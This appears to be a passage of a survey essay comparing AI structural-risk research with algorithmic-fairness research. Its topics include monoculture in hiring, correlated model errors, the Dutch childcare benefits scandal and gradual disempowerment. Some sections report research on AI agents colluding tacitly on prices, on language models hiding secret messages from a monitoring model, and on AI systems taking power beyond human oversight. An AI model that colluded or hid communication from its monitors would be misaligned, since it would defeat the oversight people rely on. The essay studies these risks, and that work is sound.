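Selbst and colleagues' criticism of abstraction can also be applied to structural-risk research. A claim that "humanity" is losing influence leaves out who had influence in the first place, much as a fairness formula leaves out the judge. In the benefits case, ministers gain power, caseworkers lose it, and many claimants never had much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a single value between 0 and 1, and acknowledges that this leaves open how people share it. If the value were an average, the ministers' gain could cancel out the caseworkers' loss.

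Using "the economy" as a unit of analysis can hide as much. Kulveit and colleagues cite labour's share of American GDP, but that figure combines a chief executive's salary with a cleaner's wages, so it could stay the same while most workers became poorer.

Structural-risk researchers can reply that nobody will see a change across a whole economy by studying one deployment. Suppose 20 agencies each employ 5,000 caseworkers, and every year each agency replaces a tenth of its remaining caseworkers with software. A researcher visits one agency in the first year, finds that claimants are satisfied and appeals work, and sees no harm in the loss of 500 posts. After ten years, the agencies' combined caseworkers have fallen from 100,000 to about 35,000. Each cut may have been reasonable, but after all of them the government depends much less on its officials' consent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*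 describes the same possibility, in which individually reasonable decisions to delegate weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions.

This reply shows that analysing some harms requires a unit larger than a deployment, though not necessarily as large as humanity. A researcher could detect the drift by adding up the staff of the 20 agencies. Selbst and colleagues accepted that every analysis has to leave something out, so the test is whether the missing detail would change the answer. A researcher asking whether a government could cut off its opponents can ignore the individual claims, but has to know how many officials would need to cooperate and whether they could refuse. The disempowerment argument would be more convincing if its supporters named the officials, workers or voters whose cooperation the state no longer needed.

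## How does each tradition study many AI systems interacting?

Fairness researchers usually study a group of AI systems by counting how often the systems make the same mistake about the same person. Multi-agent safety researchers study how AI agents respond to one another. Researchers who use only one of these approaches can miss harms that they would find with the other.

### A better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

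Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Critics of shared credit scores and hiring software mostly feared a similar shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

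In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a vendor's algorithm, which gives every customer the same list. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but the evaluators err independently. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available, and candidates accept any offer.

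Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the standard models of imperfect ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's hire is worth on average:

| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
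| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 6.19. They would each have got 6.21 if both had kept their evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

The firm that hires first gains from the better ranking, since its hire is worth 7.39 on average instead of 7.14. But the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the list its competitor just used. An independent evaluator might have noticed a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked. The second firm's hire is worth 5.00 on average instead of 5.27, so it loses slightly more than the first firm gains.

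The total loss in this example is only about 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example where it is about 4%, and they note that it can be far larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than she produces. Under a different standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The 2021 model is good evidence that sensible firms can make themselves worse off by adopting a shared algorithm, but it gives little reason to expect large losses.

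These results measure welfare by the quality of the people firms hire. They leave out what happens to a good candidate whom the shared list ranks near the bottom at every firm.

### When every system fails the same person

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, shifted attention from firms to applicants. They call it a systemic failure when every system a person meets fails that person. The concern was reasonable in hiring because more than 700 companies were using the same vendor, HireVue, by 2021.

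As with the three benefits agencies, the harm depends on whether the mistakes coincide. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three reject 0.8% of good applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their mistakes are identical, all three reject the same 20%.

Bommasani and colleagues measure the problem by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if mistakes were independent. A score of 1 means the systems fail together no more often than they would by chance. The employers who make identical mistakes score 25, because 20% is 25 times 0.8%. The score can mislead on its own. If each employer wrongly rejected only 2% of good applicants, identical mistakes would score 2,500 while shutting out a tenth as many people.

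The researchers used this measure to test their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same data or the same model will fail the same people more often. One set of experiments used 1,000 German credit records and a survey of 3.6 million Americans. The researchers trained models in groups of two or three, with each model predicting something different, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. In some groups, the models learned from the same people's records, while in others they learned from separate random samples.

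Models trained on the same records usually had more systemic failures than other groups of models, although their error rates were nearly identical. In the American data, the researchers found little sign that the models repeatedly failed the same racial groups. The models were failing the same individuals, so a standard fairness audit that compares races would have missed most of the effect. However, these experiments count any wrong prediction as a "failure", even if nobody is refused anything, as when a model wrongly predicts that someone has health insurance.

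The evidence supported the hypothesis less when the systems shared a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. The researchers tested models that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models trained from scratch on those photographs failed on the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a shared foundation model. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the models from learning the quirks of one photo collection. The results for text were closer to the hypothesis, since models failed together most when developers left the shared foundation model unchanged and trained only a small component on top of it. Sharing components can therefore increase systemic failure, but the effect depends heavily on what developers share and how they adapt it.

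### Commercial systems and the problem of hard cases

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to products that customers could buy. They record mistakes in a "failure matrix", a table with one row for each person or test item and one column for each system. If every system fails on the same person or item, that row is a systemic failure. Their data came from an audit, carried out between 2020 and 2022, of systems sold by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The systems recognised emotions in faces, spoken commands, or positive and negative opinions in text. The data covered eleven datasets, each with results from three competing systems.

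On all eleven, the three systems failed together more often than independent mistakes would explain. On a set of spoken digits, for example, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

The products improved over time, though mostly for people whom other products already served well. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for judging opinions improved by a net 303 correct answers on a dataset of 12,000 reviews. Among the reviews that both its rivals misread, it corrected 78 but began to misread 78 others, so the number that every system misread did not fall. Across all the improvements Toups and colleagues studied, only about 10% of the corrections were on items that both other systems had failed, although such items made up 27% of the errors the improving system could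 have corrected. A company has little reason to notice this, because a correction raises its accuracy score by the same amount whether or not its rivals already had the right answer.

In their medical example, two AI models and two dermatologists judged whether skin growths in 656 photographs were malignant, and their answers were checked against biopsy results. Earlier research had found that both the models and the doctors were less accurate on darker skin. Toups and colleagues asked how often both models, or both doctors, were wrong about the same photograph. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, compared with 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. A second opinion from the other model would therefore have been least useful to patients with dark skin.

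The doctors showed no significant difference of this kind between skin tones. But their judgements were more alike than the models' for every skin tone, so replacing the models with doctors would not have produced more independent opinions. The study covered two models, two doctors and a few hundred photographs, so it can show that such a disparity exists in these systems, but not how common it is in medicine.

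Systems that share no components can also fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose three employers' systems each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. A quarter of good applicants have unusual careers, and each system rejects 65% of them but only 5% of the rest. Even if the systems make independent mistakes within each group, 6.9% of good applicants are rejected by all three. This is almost nine times the 0.8% expected if the mistakes were independent across all good applicants.

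Toups and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. On photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together no more often than chance would predict. But the commercial systems also misread some faces on which nearly all human judges agreed. Toups and colleagues chose independence as their baseline because a case can be hard for one kind of judge and easy for another. For example, unusual careers may be hard for hiring software only because all the vendors trained it on ordinary ones. A researcher who adjusted for difficulty would then hide the problem she wanted to measure.

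*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the standard of independence or the set of models and questions, and concludes that every measurement of monoculture is relative to such choices. An applicant rejected by every employer is unemployed whichever standard the analyst uses. The choice of standard matters more for the remedy, since buying software from different vendors would help if shared components caused the failures, but not if the same people are hard for any vendor's software to judge.

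### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models from many companies. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

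Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If an employer buys a second top model to get an independent opinion, that opinion may be less independent than the employer hopes. However, the measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are more plausible than others, so part of the agreement may only reflect good models making the same plausible mistakes.

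The researchers also simulated hiring by having 20 models score real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, the figure would have been 75%, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Firms should reject applicants who don't suit the job, so only part of the gap between 0.3% and 20% is unfair.

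A second simulation, by Kim and colleagues, gave each of 30 firms one vacancy and let 60 applicants choose among their offers. Half the applicants therefore ended up without a job, whatever software the firms used. Those who found jobs were happiest with them when every firm used the same model, because the applicants at the top of the shared list received every offer and could choose their favourite. Monoculture also reduced the advantage of people who had time to apply everywhere. When every firm used the same model, an applicant who made 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who made one. When firms chose independently and at random, that applicant was about seven times as likely.

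Interviews are a poor guide to who ends up unemployed, because firms that lose their first choice make other offers. But the happiness figure covers only the 30 people who found jobs. If the 30 who did not are rejected every time they look for work, the others' satisfaction does little to help them. People who write about systemic exclusion worry most about this repeated rejection, which a single round of hiring cannot show.

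Employers may be able to avoid it without giving up accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that earlier research found many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. Firms could choose different ones, although the leaderboard results suggest they would need to check that the models behave differently, not just that they come from different companies.

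### Agents that respond to one another

The failure matrix treats each system's answer as unaffected by the other systems. If Google changes its speech recogniser, Amazon's still gives the same answer to the same recording. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report organised by the Cooperative AI Foundation, instead covers AI agents that adapt to what other agents do.

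"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" describes three "failure modes" for groups of AI agents, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as an arrangement among sellers to keep prices high.

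The report illustrates miscoordination with an experiment on driving. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another on Indian rules. One set of rules required drivers to move right and the other required them to move left. When the two copies had to clear a two-lane road together, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulated cases, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each model followed its rules correctly, and both had the goal of letting the ambulance through. Using different hiring systems can give a rejected applicant a second chance, but this simulation, though simple, shows that differences between systems can cause harm when they have to coordinate, as drivers do to avoid a crash.

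The report also names seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three failure modes:

- Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another does not, as when a seller knows that a used car is faulty.
- Network effects occur when a small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of a whole group. In one experiment the report describes, a single harmful image could spread malicious instructions through as many as a million agents.
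- Selection pressures favour some kinds of agent over others. Customers might keep buying the agent that drives the hardest bargain, for instance, even if everyone would prefer a world of gentler ones.
- Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops and other unstable patterns. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook.
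- Problems of commitment and trust prevent agents from making promises that others can believe. The opposite ability is also dangerous, because an agent that can bind itself to a promise can bind itself to a threat.
- Emergent agency means that a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security covers attacks that exploit the connections between agents, or that many agents carry out together.

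Hammond and colleagues admit that these categories overlap, and the list does not rank the factors by importance. It is more useful as a guide to what testing a single agent misses. For example, a developer who examined only one of the driving models would have learned nothing about the other model's rules.

### Collusion without an agreement

The report's best real example of collusion comes from German petrol stations. From 2017, many stations adopted software that adjusts prices using data on past sales, the weather and competitors. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised stations' margins, the difference between their prices and the regional wholesale price, by 9% in markets with at least two stations and by 28% in markets with exactly two. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would cost drivers a little over 2 cents more per litre.

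Hammond and colleagues say these results strongly suggest that the algorithms learned to collude. A station that cuts its price gains little if its neighbour's software matches the cut within minutes, so both programs can learn that cutting prices does not pay, without anyone proposing a deal. The larger effect with two stations fits this explanation, because two sellers can settle on a high price more easily than ten can. But better software might also raise margins by predicting when drivers will pay more. Researchers can separate the two explanations by looking at stations with no local competitor, which have nobody to collude with, so any increase in their margins must have another cause.

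More capable agents could also send each other hidden messages. The report describes a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the experiment tested whether they could do it, not whether they would do so without being told. The result still matters for safety because several plans for controlling advanced AI rely on one model to report another's misconduct.

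Agents that share a model may not need to learn from each other or communicate at all. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten agents that bet on the answers to questions. A market normally does better than one forecaster because the participants' mistakes partly cancel out. Here the ten agents all ran on the same model, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. For *N* agents whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is:

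*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, this gives 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4 independent agents. Ten agents built on a Mistral model were equivalent to only 1.2. The market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the market may not have made the forecasts worse, but it clearly did not produce the improvement that ten independent forecasters would have.

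The honest agents were not colluding, since they gained nothing at anyone's expense and nobody wanted them to agree. But the same similarity could be profitable in other settings. If ten petrol companies used the same model to set prices, it might recommend similar prices to all of them from the first day. Hammond and colleagues also discuss how an agent might cooperate with a near-copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Such cooperation would be welcome between armies but harmful between sellers. Algorithmic monoculture, which fairness researchers study as a source of repeated mistakes, could therefore also make collusion easier.

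### Fairness in multi-agent research

Hammond and colleagues tested how errors travel through a chain of models. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and answered the questions after each rewrite. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lowered accuracy by only about 6% of its previous level, so an editor who checked one rewrite might have found it acceptable.

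The report presents this experiment under a heading about falsities and bias, but the experiment measured only factual accuracy. It also cannot distinguish a rewrite that got a fact wrong from one that left it out, and a cheerful article for teenagers might reasonably leave out many facts. The evidence on bias comes from a similar experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, who found that passing stories along a chain of models could reinforce gender stereotypes.

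In their section on ethics, Hammond and colleagues explain how small amounts of unfairness can add up even if the systems never communicate. Suppose three training schemes each have five places to divide between two equally deserving neighbourhoods. Each scheme has to give one neighbourhood three places and the other two, which is the fairest split possible. If all three favour the same neighbourhood, the totals are 9 and 6. If they coordinate, the totals can be 8 and 7. Fairness can therefore require systems to cooperate, although the researchers fear such cooperation in a market.

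Hammond and colleagues call the question of how fairness guarantees combine "little-understood". That is accurate for mathematical guarantees, but fairness researchers had by then spent several years measuring how often separate systems fail the same person. Hammond and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Raghavan and the 2022 paper on systemic failure in a passage about documenting which systems share components, but they do not use the measurements from that work when they discuss unfairness.

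The ethics section also raises a concern about "agentic inequality," the gap between people with powerful AI agents and people with weak ones or none. The failure matrix doesn't cover this concern. When two people's agents negotiate over rent or a salary, the stronger agent may get the better deal every time. Users can increasingly buy better performance by paying for more computing time, so the richer person may also have the stronger agent. The poorer person's agent might lose even if it works perfectly and nobody suffers a wrong prediction. Existing systems also tend to serve English speakers better.

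### What each approach leaves out

In most of the fairness studies, people cannot respond to the systems that judge them, and the systems do not respond to one another. A patient whose skin growth is classified from a photograph cannot seek another opinion, and a rejected applicant in the failure matrix cannot rewrite her CV. This makes measurement simple and lets researchers identify exactly who loses, but studies designed this way cannot detect harm that develops as the systems adapt.

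Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper is a partial exception, because the firms in its model consider their competitor's choice when choosing a ranking method, as agents in a multi-agent study would. But the firms choose only once, and the candidates still accept any offer. Kim and colleagues let applicants choose among offers and found that this changed the effect of monoculture considerably. The two traditions are therefore closer in their mathematics than in the data they usually use.

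Multi-agent researchers, by contrast, can show that prices rise as programs adapt, but they often treat the people who pay as a single group. They might report an average increase of 2 cents a litre, for example, without separating commuters who have to drive 60 kilometres to work from people who can take the train.

A harm could also involve both kinds of problem. Suppose each of three employers in a town uses one program to screen applicants and another to set pay. If the screening programs make independent mistakes and each wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, 9.6% of good applicants get exactly one offer. Toups and colleagues would not count these people as systemic failures, and they reason that getting a first offer usually matters much more than getting a second. But if the pay-setting programs learn to recognise applicants who have no other offer, they can set lower pay for those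 applicants. A second offer could then be worth a large part of someone's salary. A failure matrix would record that these people had found work, and a study of average pay might show only a small decline.

### Measuring both at once

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, try to combine the two concerns. They study harm to large parts of society that emerges from interactions between AI agents and that nobody could predict from one agent alone. They count people and organisations as agents too, so their analysis can include a human caseworker. They regard the work of Hammond and colleagues as the closest to their own, but put more emphasis on consequences for society as a whole.

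Darius and colleagues work by constructing scenarios. In one, AI agents that trade power on an electricity grid herd, collude tacitly and develop their own ways of communicating. These are typical subjects for multi-agent safety. The other concerns social welfare and a pattern they call "implicit social scoring". Social scoring usually means rating people on their general conduct and treating them accordingly, which has long worried critics of automated government. Darius and colleagues connect it to social norms that emerge among AI agents, so they explain a typical fairness concern with a mechanism from multi-agent research.

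Scenarios are a reasonable way to start when few such systems exist. Researchers can use them to identify a mechanism that neither tradition would have looked for, but not to determine how often it occurs or how many people it would affect. To measure that, they would have to track both the people and the agents.

Researchers could begin by running the invented town's screening and pay-setting programs on the same applicants under four conditions. The programs would use either one shared model or several different ones, and they would either be able to react to one another's decisions or not. If the same people failed everywhere only when the programs shared a model, the cause would be correlated error. If pay fell only when the programs could react, the cause would be adaptation. If pay fell furthest when the programs both shared a model and could react, monoculture would be making the interaction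 worse.

The researchers would need to link each applicant's results across all employers, because averages for each employer would not show which applicants every employer rejected. They would also need a chronological record of the information each program had received before it acted. They would have to choose their standard of independence before seeing the results, since *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* shows how easily a later choice could make the effect disappear. They would also have to report losses by person and by group as well as in total.

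Outside a simulation, getting the data would be the hardest part. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards could track correlated errors using the answers they already collect. Those answers don't show adaptation, however. The evidence for it is in the records of competing companies, and Toups and colleagues observe that a decision-maker often cannot see what the others have decided about the same person.

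## Is the harm to humanity as a whole or to particular groups?

Structural-risk researchers mostly fear losses to humanity as a whole, while sociotechnical critics mostly study losses to particular groups. Either kind of loss can happen without the other, so a researcher who measures only one can miss the other.

### The footnote on justice

Kulveit and colleagues describe today's economies and states as "fairly aligned", meaning that these systems broadly give people what they want. In a footnote, they say they do not intend to argue whether such systems are "ethical or just".

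This restriction makes their argument easier to accept. Two people who disagree about whether wages are fair can still agree that companies would have less reason to serve people who earn none. But it also allows a society to count as fairly well aligned while treating some of its members very badly, as long as most people get most of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues mention legally mandated discrimination, but only as an example of how culture can push the economy and the state in a harmful direction.

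The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, says that structural injustice exists when institutions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of being dominated or of lacking the means to develop and use their abilities. The same institutions give other people power over them or abundant resources.

Young's example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. Workers in such chains often earned less than 6% of the retail price. Firms near the bottom faced strong competition and had little money to spare, so a factory owner who paid workers more might have lost the order. Young thought that everyone who takes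 part in such a process, including the shopper, shares responsibility for changing it, even if they never intended the result.

Young's account resembles Critch's story of companies that cannot afford to keep their staff, because in both, competition limits what a well-meaning participant can do. However, her definition requires one group to be worse placed than another, whereas a disaster that struck everyone equally could satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk.

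Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applied Young's idea to fairness research. Most fairness metrics come from theories about how to distribute goods such as loans or hospital treatment, and Kasirzadeh argues that they leave out structural injustice. For example, a bank's model might approve men and women with the same savings and income at the same rate. It would refuse a single mother whose childcare costs have used up her savings, as it would a man with no savings. The model satisfies the metric, which does not account for why so many women have no savings. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, similarly treat AI bias as a form of structural injustice, which arises when AI systems and other social factors together worsen existing inequalities.

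### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The scandal that brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021 shows how much of such an injustice can lie outside the model. Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax administration pays in advance and checks later. From 2013, its benefits office used a model trained on past files to score applications for the risk of error, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

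A high score led only to an inspection; it was the repayment rule that ruined families. If parents could not document all their costs, or had not paid a small part of their own contribution, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this rule until October 2019. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to all customers of childminding agencies they suspected, so many victims may never have had a high score.

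A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and tax officials. The government has adopted the phrase. In a letter to the Dutch senate, Ministerie van Financiën's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026), the state secretary wrote that the government had done the victims unprecedented injustice.

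Nobody knows exactly how many families this affected, because officials count only the parents who applied for compensation. The government notice *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) reports that 69,000 people applied and the authorities recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims. The authorities may have wrongly refused some parents and wrongly recognised others. They at first refused 14,805 of the parents they later recognised, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The newspaper NRC cited seven people closely involved in the assessments who said that at least 20,000 parents had been wrongly recognised. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relayed the NRC report and added that the ministry would not ask for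 the money back.

NRC's sources estimate that at most about 23,000 of the recognised parents were genuine victims. Their estimate is not an audit, and the official figure remains 43,000. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary accepted that the reports had rightly raised questions in parliament, but did not go as far as accepting the estimate. Neither number includes the victims' children or shows how many parents the model had selected.

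### What a fairer model would have changed

The case fits Young's definition only in part. She distinguishes structural injustice from the wrongdoing of one agent and from a state's wilfully repressive policies. An identifiable office chose to use nationality in the model, and a regulator could fine the tax administration for it. The repayments are closer to what Young had in mind. Parliament passed a strict law, politicians demanded action against fraud, officials interpreted the law strictly, and judges deferred to them. Most of these people followed their institutions' accepted rules.

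A hypothetical example can show the difference between the two problems. Suppose the office inspects 1,000 applications a year, a tenth of all applicants are foreign nationals, and one in five files has a gap in its paperwork, regardless of nationality. If the office chose files at random, it would inspect the files of about 100 foreign nationals and 900 Dutch citizens. It would demand full repayment from 20 families in the first group and 180 in the second. If a biased model selected 300 foreign nationals and 700 Dutch citizens, the office would demand full repayment from 60 families in the first group and 140 in the second.

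Removing the bias would spare 40 foreign families and put 40 Dutch families in their place, so 200 families would face ruin either way. That would be fairer, and an auditor who tested the model for discrimination could approve it, but only a change to the repayment rule would reduce that number. Kasirzadeh's objection to fairness metrics applies here, because a metric that compares the two groups does not measure what the state does to the people it selects.

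The case also poses a problem for the idea of implicit alignment. Many of these parents had jobs, so the state needed their labour and taxes, which, according to Kulveit and colleagues, should have given it a reason to look after them. But a state that needs workers in general can still manage without a few tens of thousands of them. Even the official count of 43,000 is only about one in 400 of the country's residents. Explicit control protected some of the parents even less. Only Dutch citizens can vote in national elections, so the foreign nationals whom the model treated as riskier had no say in choosing the parliament that wrote the law.

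This shows that people start with very different amounts of protection, and that a state can depend on human labour and still ruin some of the people who supply it. It does not refute the disempowerment argument, which is about what happens when a state no longer needs its population as a whole.

### Two losses that neither measure shares

Imagine a society of 100 people, and suppose that someone could measure influence in units. Ninety people have 1 unit each and ten have 0.5, which makes a total of 95. This society could lose influence in two ways:

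| | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.5 | 95 |
| The ten lose everything to the ninety | about 1.06 | 0 | 95 |
| Everyone loses half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.5 |

In the first case, the ten lose all 5 of their units of influence to the ninety, who share them. Humanity as a whole has lost nothing by this measure, although a tenth of its members can no longer affect anything. In the second case, the total falls by half, but each of the ninety still has twice as much influence as each of the ten, so a researcher who tracked only the ratio between the groups would find no change.

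A society needs to measure both harm to humanity as a whole and harm to particular groups, because a measure of one can miss the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a single value for human influence, which could stay the same if some groups lost influence to others. A fairness metric that compares groups could stay the same if a benefits agency began to wrong claimants in every group at an equal rate.

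An equal percentage loss can also do unequal harm. Suppose a person needs 0.3 units of influence to get a wrong decision reversed, by finding a lawyer or interesting a journalist. After everyone loses half their influence, the ninety can still do this but the ten cannot. Influence does not come in units, and much of it depends on whom a person can persuade to act with her. But if people need some minimum of influence to defend themselves, a general decline should hurt the weakest people first.

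### Does talk of humanity hide present harms?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise how AI companies and their supporters talk about humanity. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, and they trace the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to escape accountability.

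The Dutch case illustrates the point about accountability. A mother in Rotterdam can go to court over the allowance she had to repay and say how much she lost, but nobody can sue on behalf of humanity's future. No particular person can hold a company to a promise to benefit everyone, and if the company is also harming people now, the promise can make their complaints look small.

The historical part of the charge has less force against gradual disempowerment. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the ambition to build such systems came from, whether states would neglect people they no longer needed is a separate question. Kulveit and colleagues also warn about the technology's effects rather than promise that it will benefit humanity.

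One passage in Kulveit and colleagues' paper shows how writing about humanity can obscure what happened to a particular group. To illustrate relative disempowerment in culture, they compare the future of humanity to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce remarkable work and share it widely, yet their cultures are marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture could similarly flourish while losing influence. They don't mention the conquest and dispossession that made these cultures marginal, or conclude from the example that some people have already lost control over the institutions around them to other people, without AI.

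Structural-risk researchers can reply that a loss shared by everyone would also remove the means of redress. Dutch parents obtained compensation because journalists investigated, lawyers and members of parliament kept asking questions, and the country's highest administrative court reversed its position. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*, the government has set aside €11.7 billion for redress. The victims had too little influence to obtain compensation alone and relied on people whom the state could not ignore. If gradual disempowerment meant that officials no longer had to listen to anyone, future victims would have nobody who could help them in this way.

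This is a good reason for someone who cares about the Dutch parents to care about humanity's influence too, but it does little to justify putting present harms second, because redress is already slow for people with little power. Rijksoverheid reported that about 9,000 parents were waiting for a commission to assess their actual losses when officials calculated that it would need another 15 years, and that the government asked them to choose a faster route. A foundation that runs one of the faster routes was handling about 300 applications a month in 2026. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, it would have to handle at least 675 a month to make an offer to every parent entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027.

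If people in general lost influence, these parents would lose a remedy that already barely works. Anyone who uses their case to show why humanity must keep its influence therefore has a reason to strengthen courts, newspapers and appeals offices now.

### What if a few people keep all the power?

AI might also leave most people powerless without humanity as a whole losing control. In the society of 100, one person could take all 95 units. The other 99 people would then have nothing, although the total would be the same as at the start.

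Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three outcomes. Domination is when someone has illegitimate power over another person. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming ties with other people. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Bales uses these terms to examine what would follow if AI systems seized power, but the first two can also describe what people do to one another. A dictator's subjects may suffer both, yet humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human being still decides where society goes.

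If AI systems do what their owners or commanders tell them, the people giving the orders hold the power those systems provide. Davidson therefore expects that power to pass to the few people who own a lot of capital. A ruler who used software to do the work of officials and soldiers would also need few accomplices. Better alignment would not prevent this concentration of power, and could make it easier.

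Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that much of the existing debate is about the concentration of power among humans, but they argue that much of the power could instead pass to AI systems, because these would operate too fast, at too large a scale and with too much complexity for anyone to oversee. Some systems might in effect own themselves. Even the few human owners might then keep only their legal title.

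This reply is plausible for owners who have to keep up with rivals, but weaker for a ruler without rivals. He could tell his machines to work more slowly and report to him in terms he understands, with little loss. Both sides could also be right about different periods. A few people might first take power from everyone else and later lose it to their machines. In the invented society, the first step would leave 99 people with no influence and the total at 95, and the second would reduce the total to zero. A researcher who looked just at humanity's total influence would warn of a loss only at the second step, after almost everyone had already lost theirs.

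### What each outcome means for people with little influence

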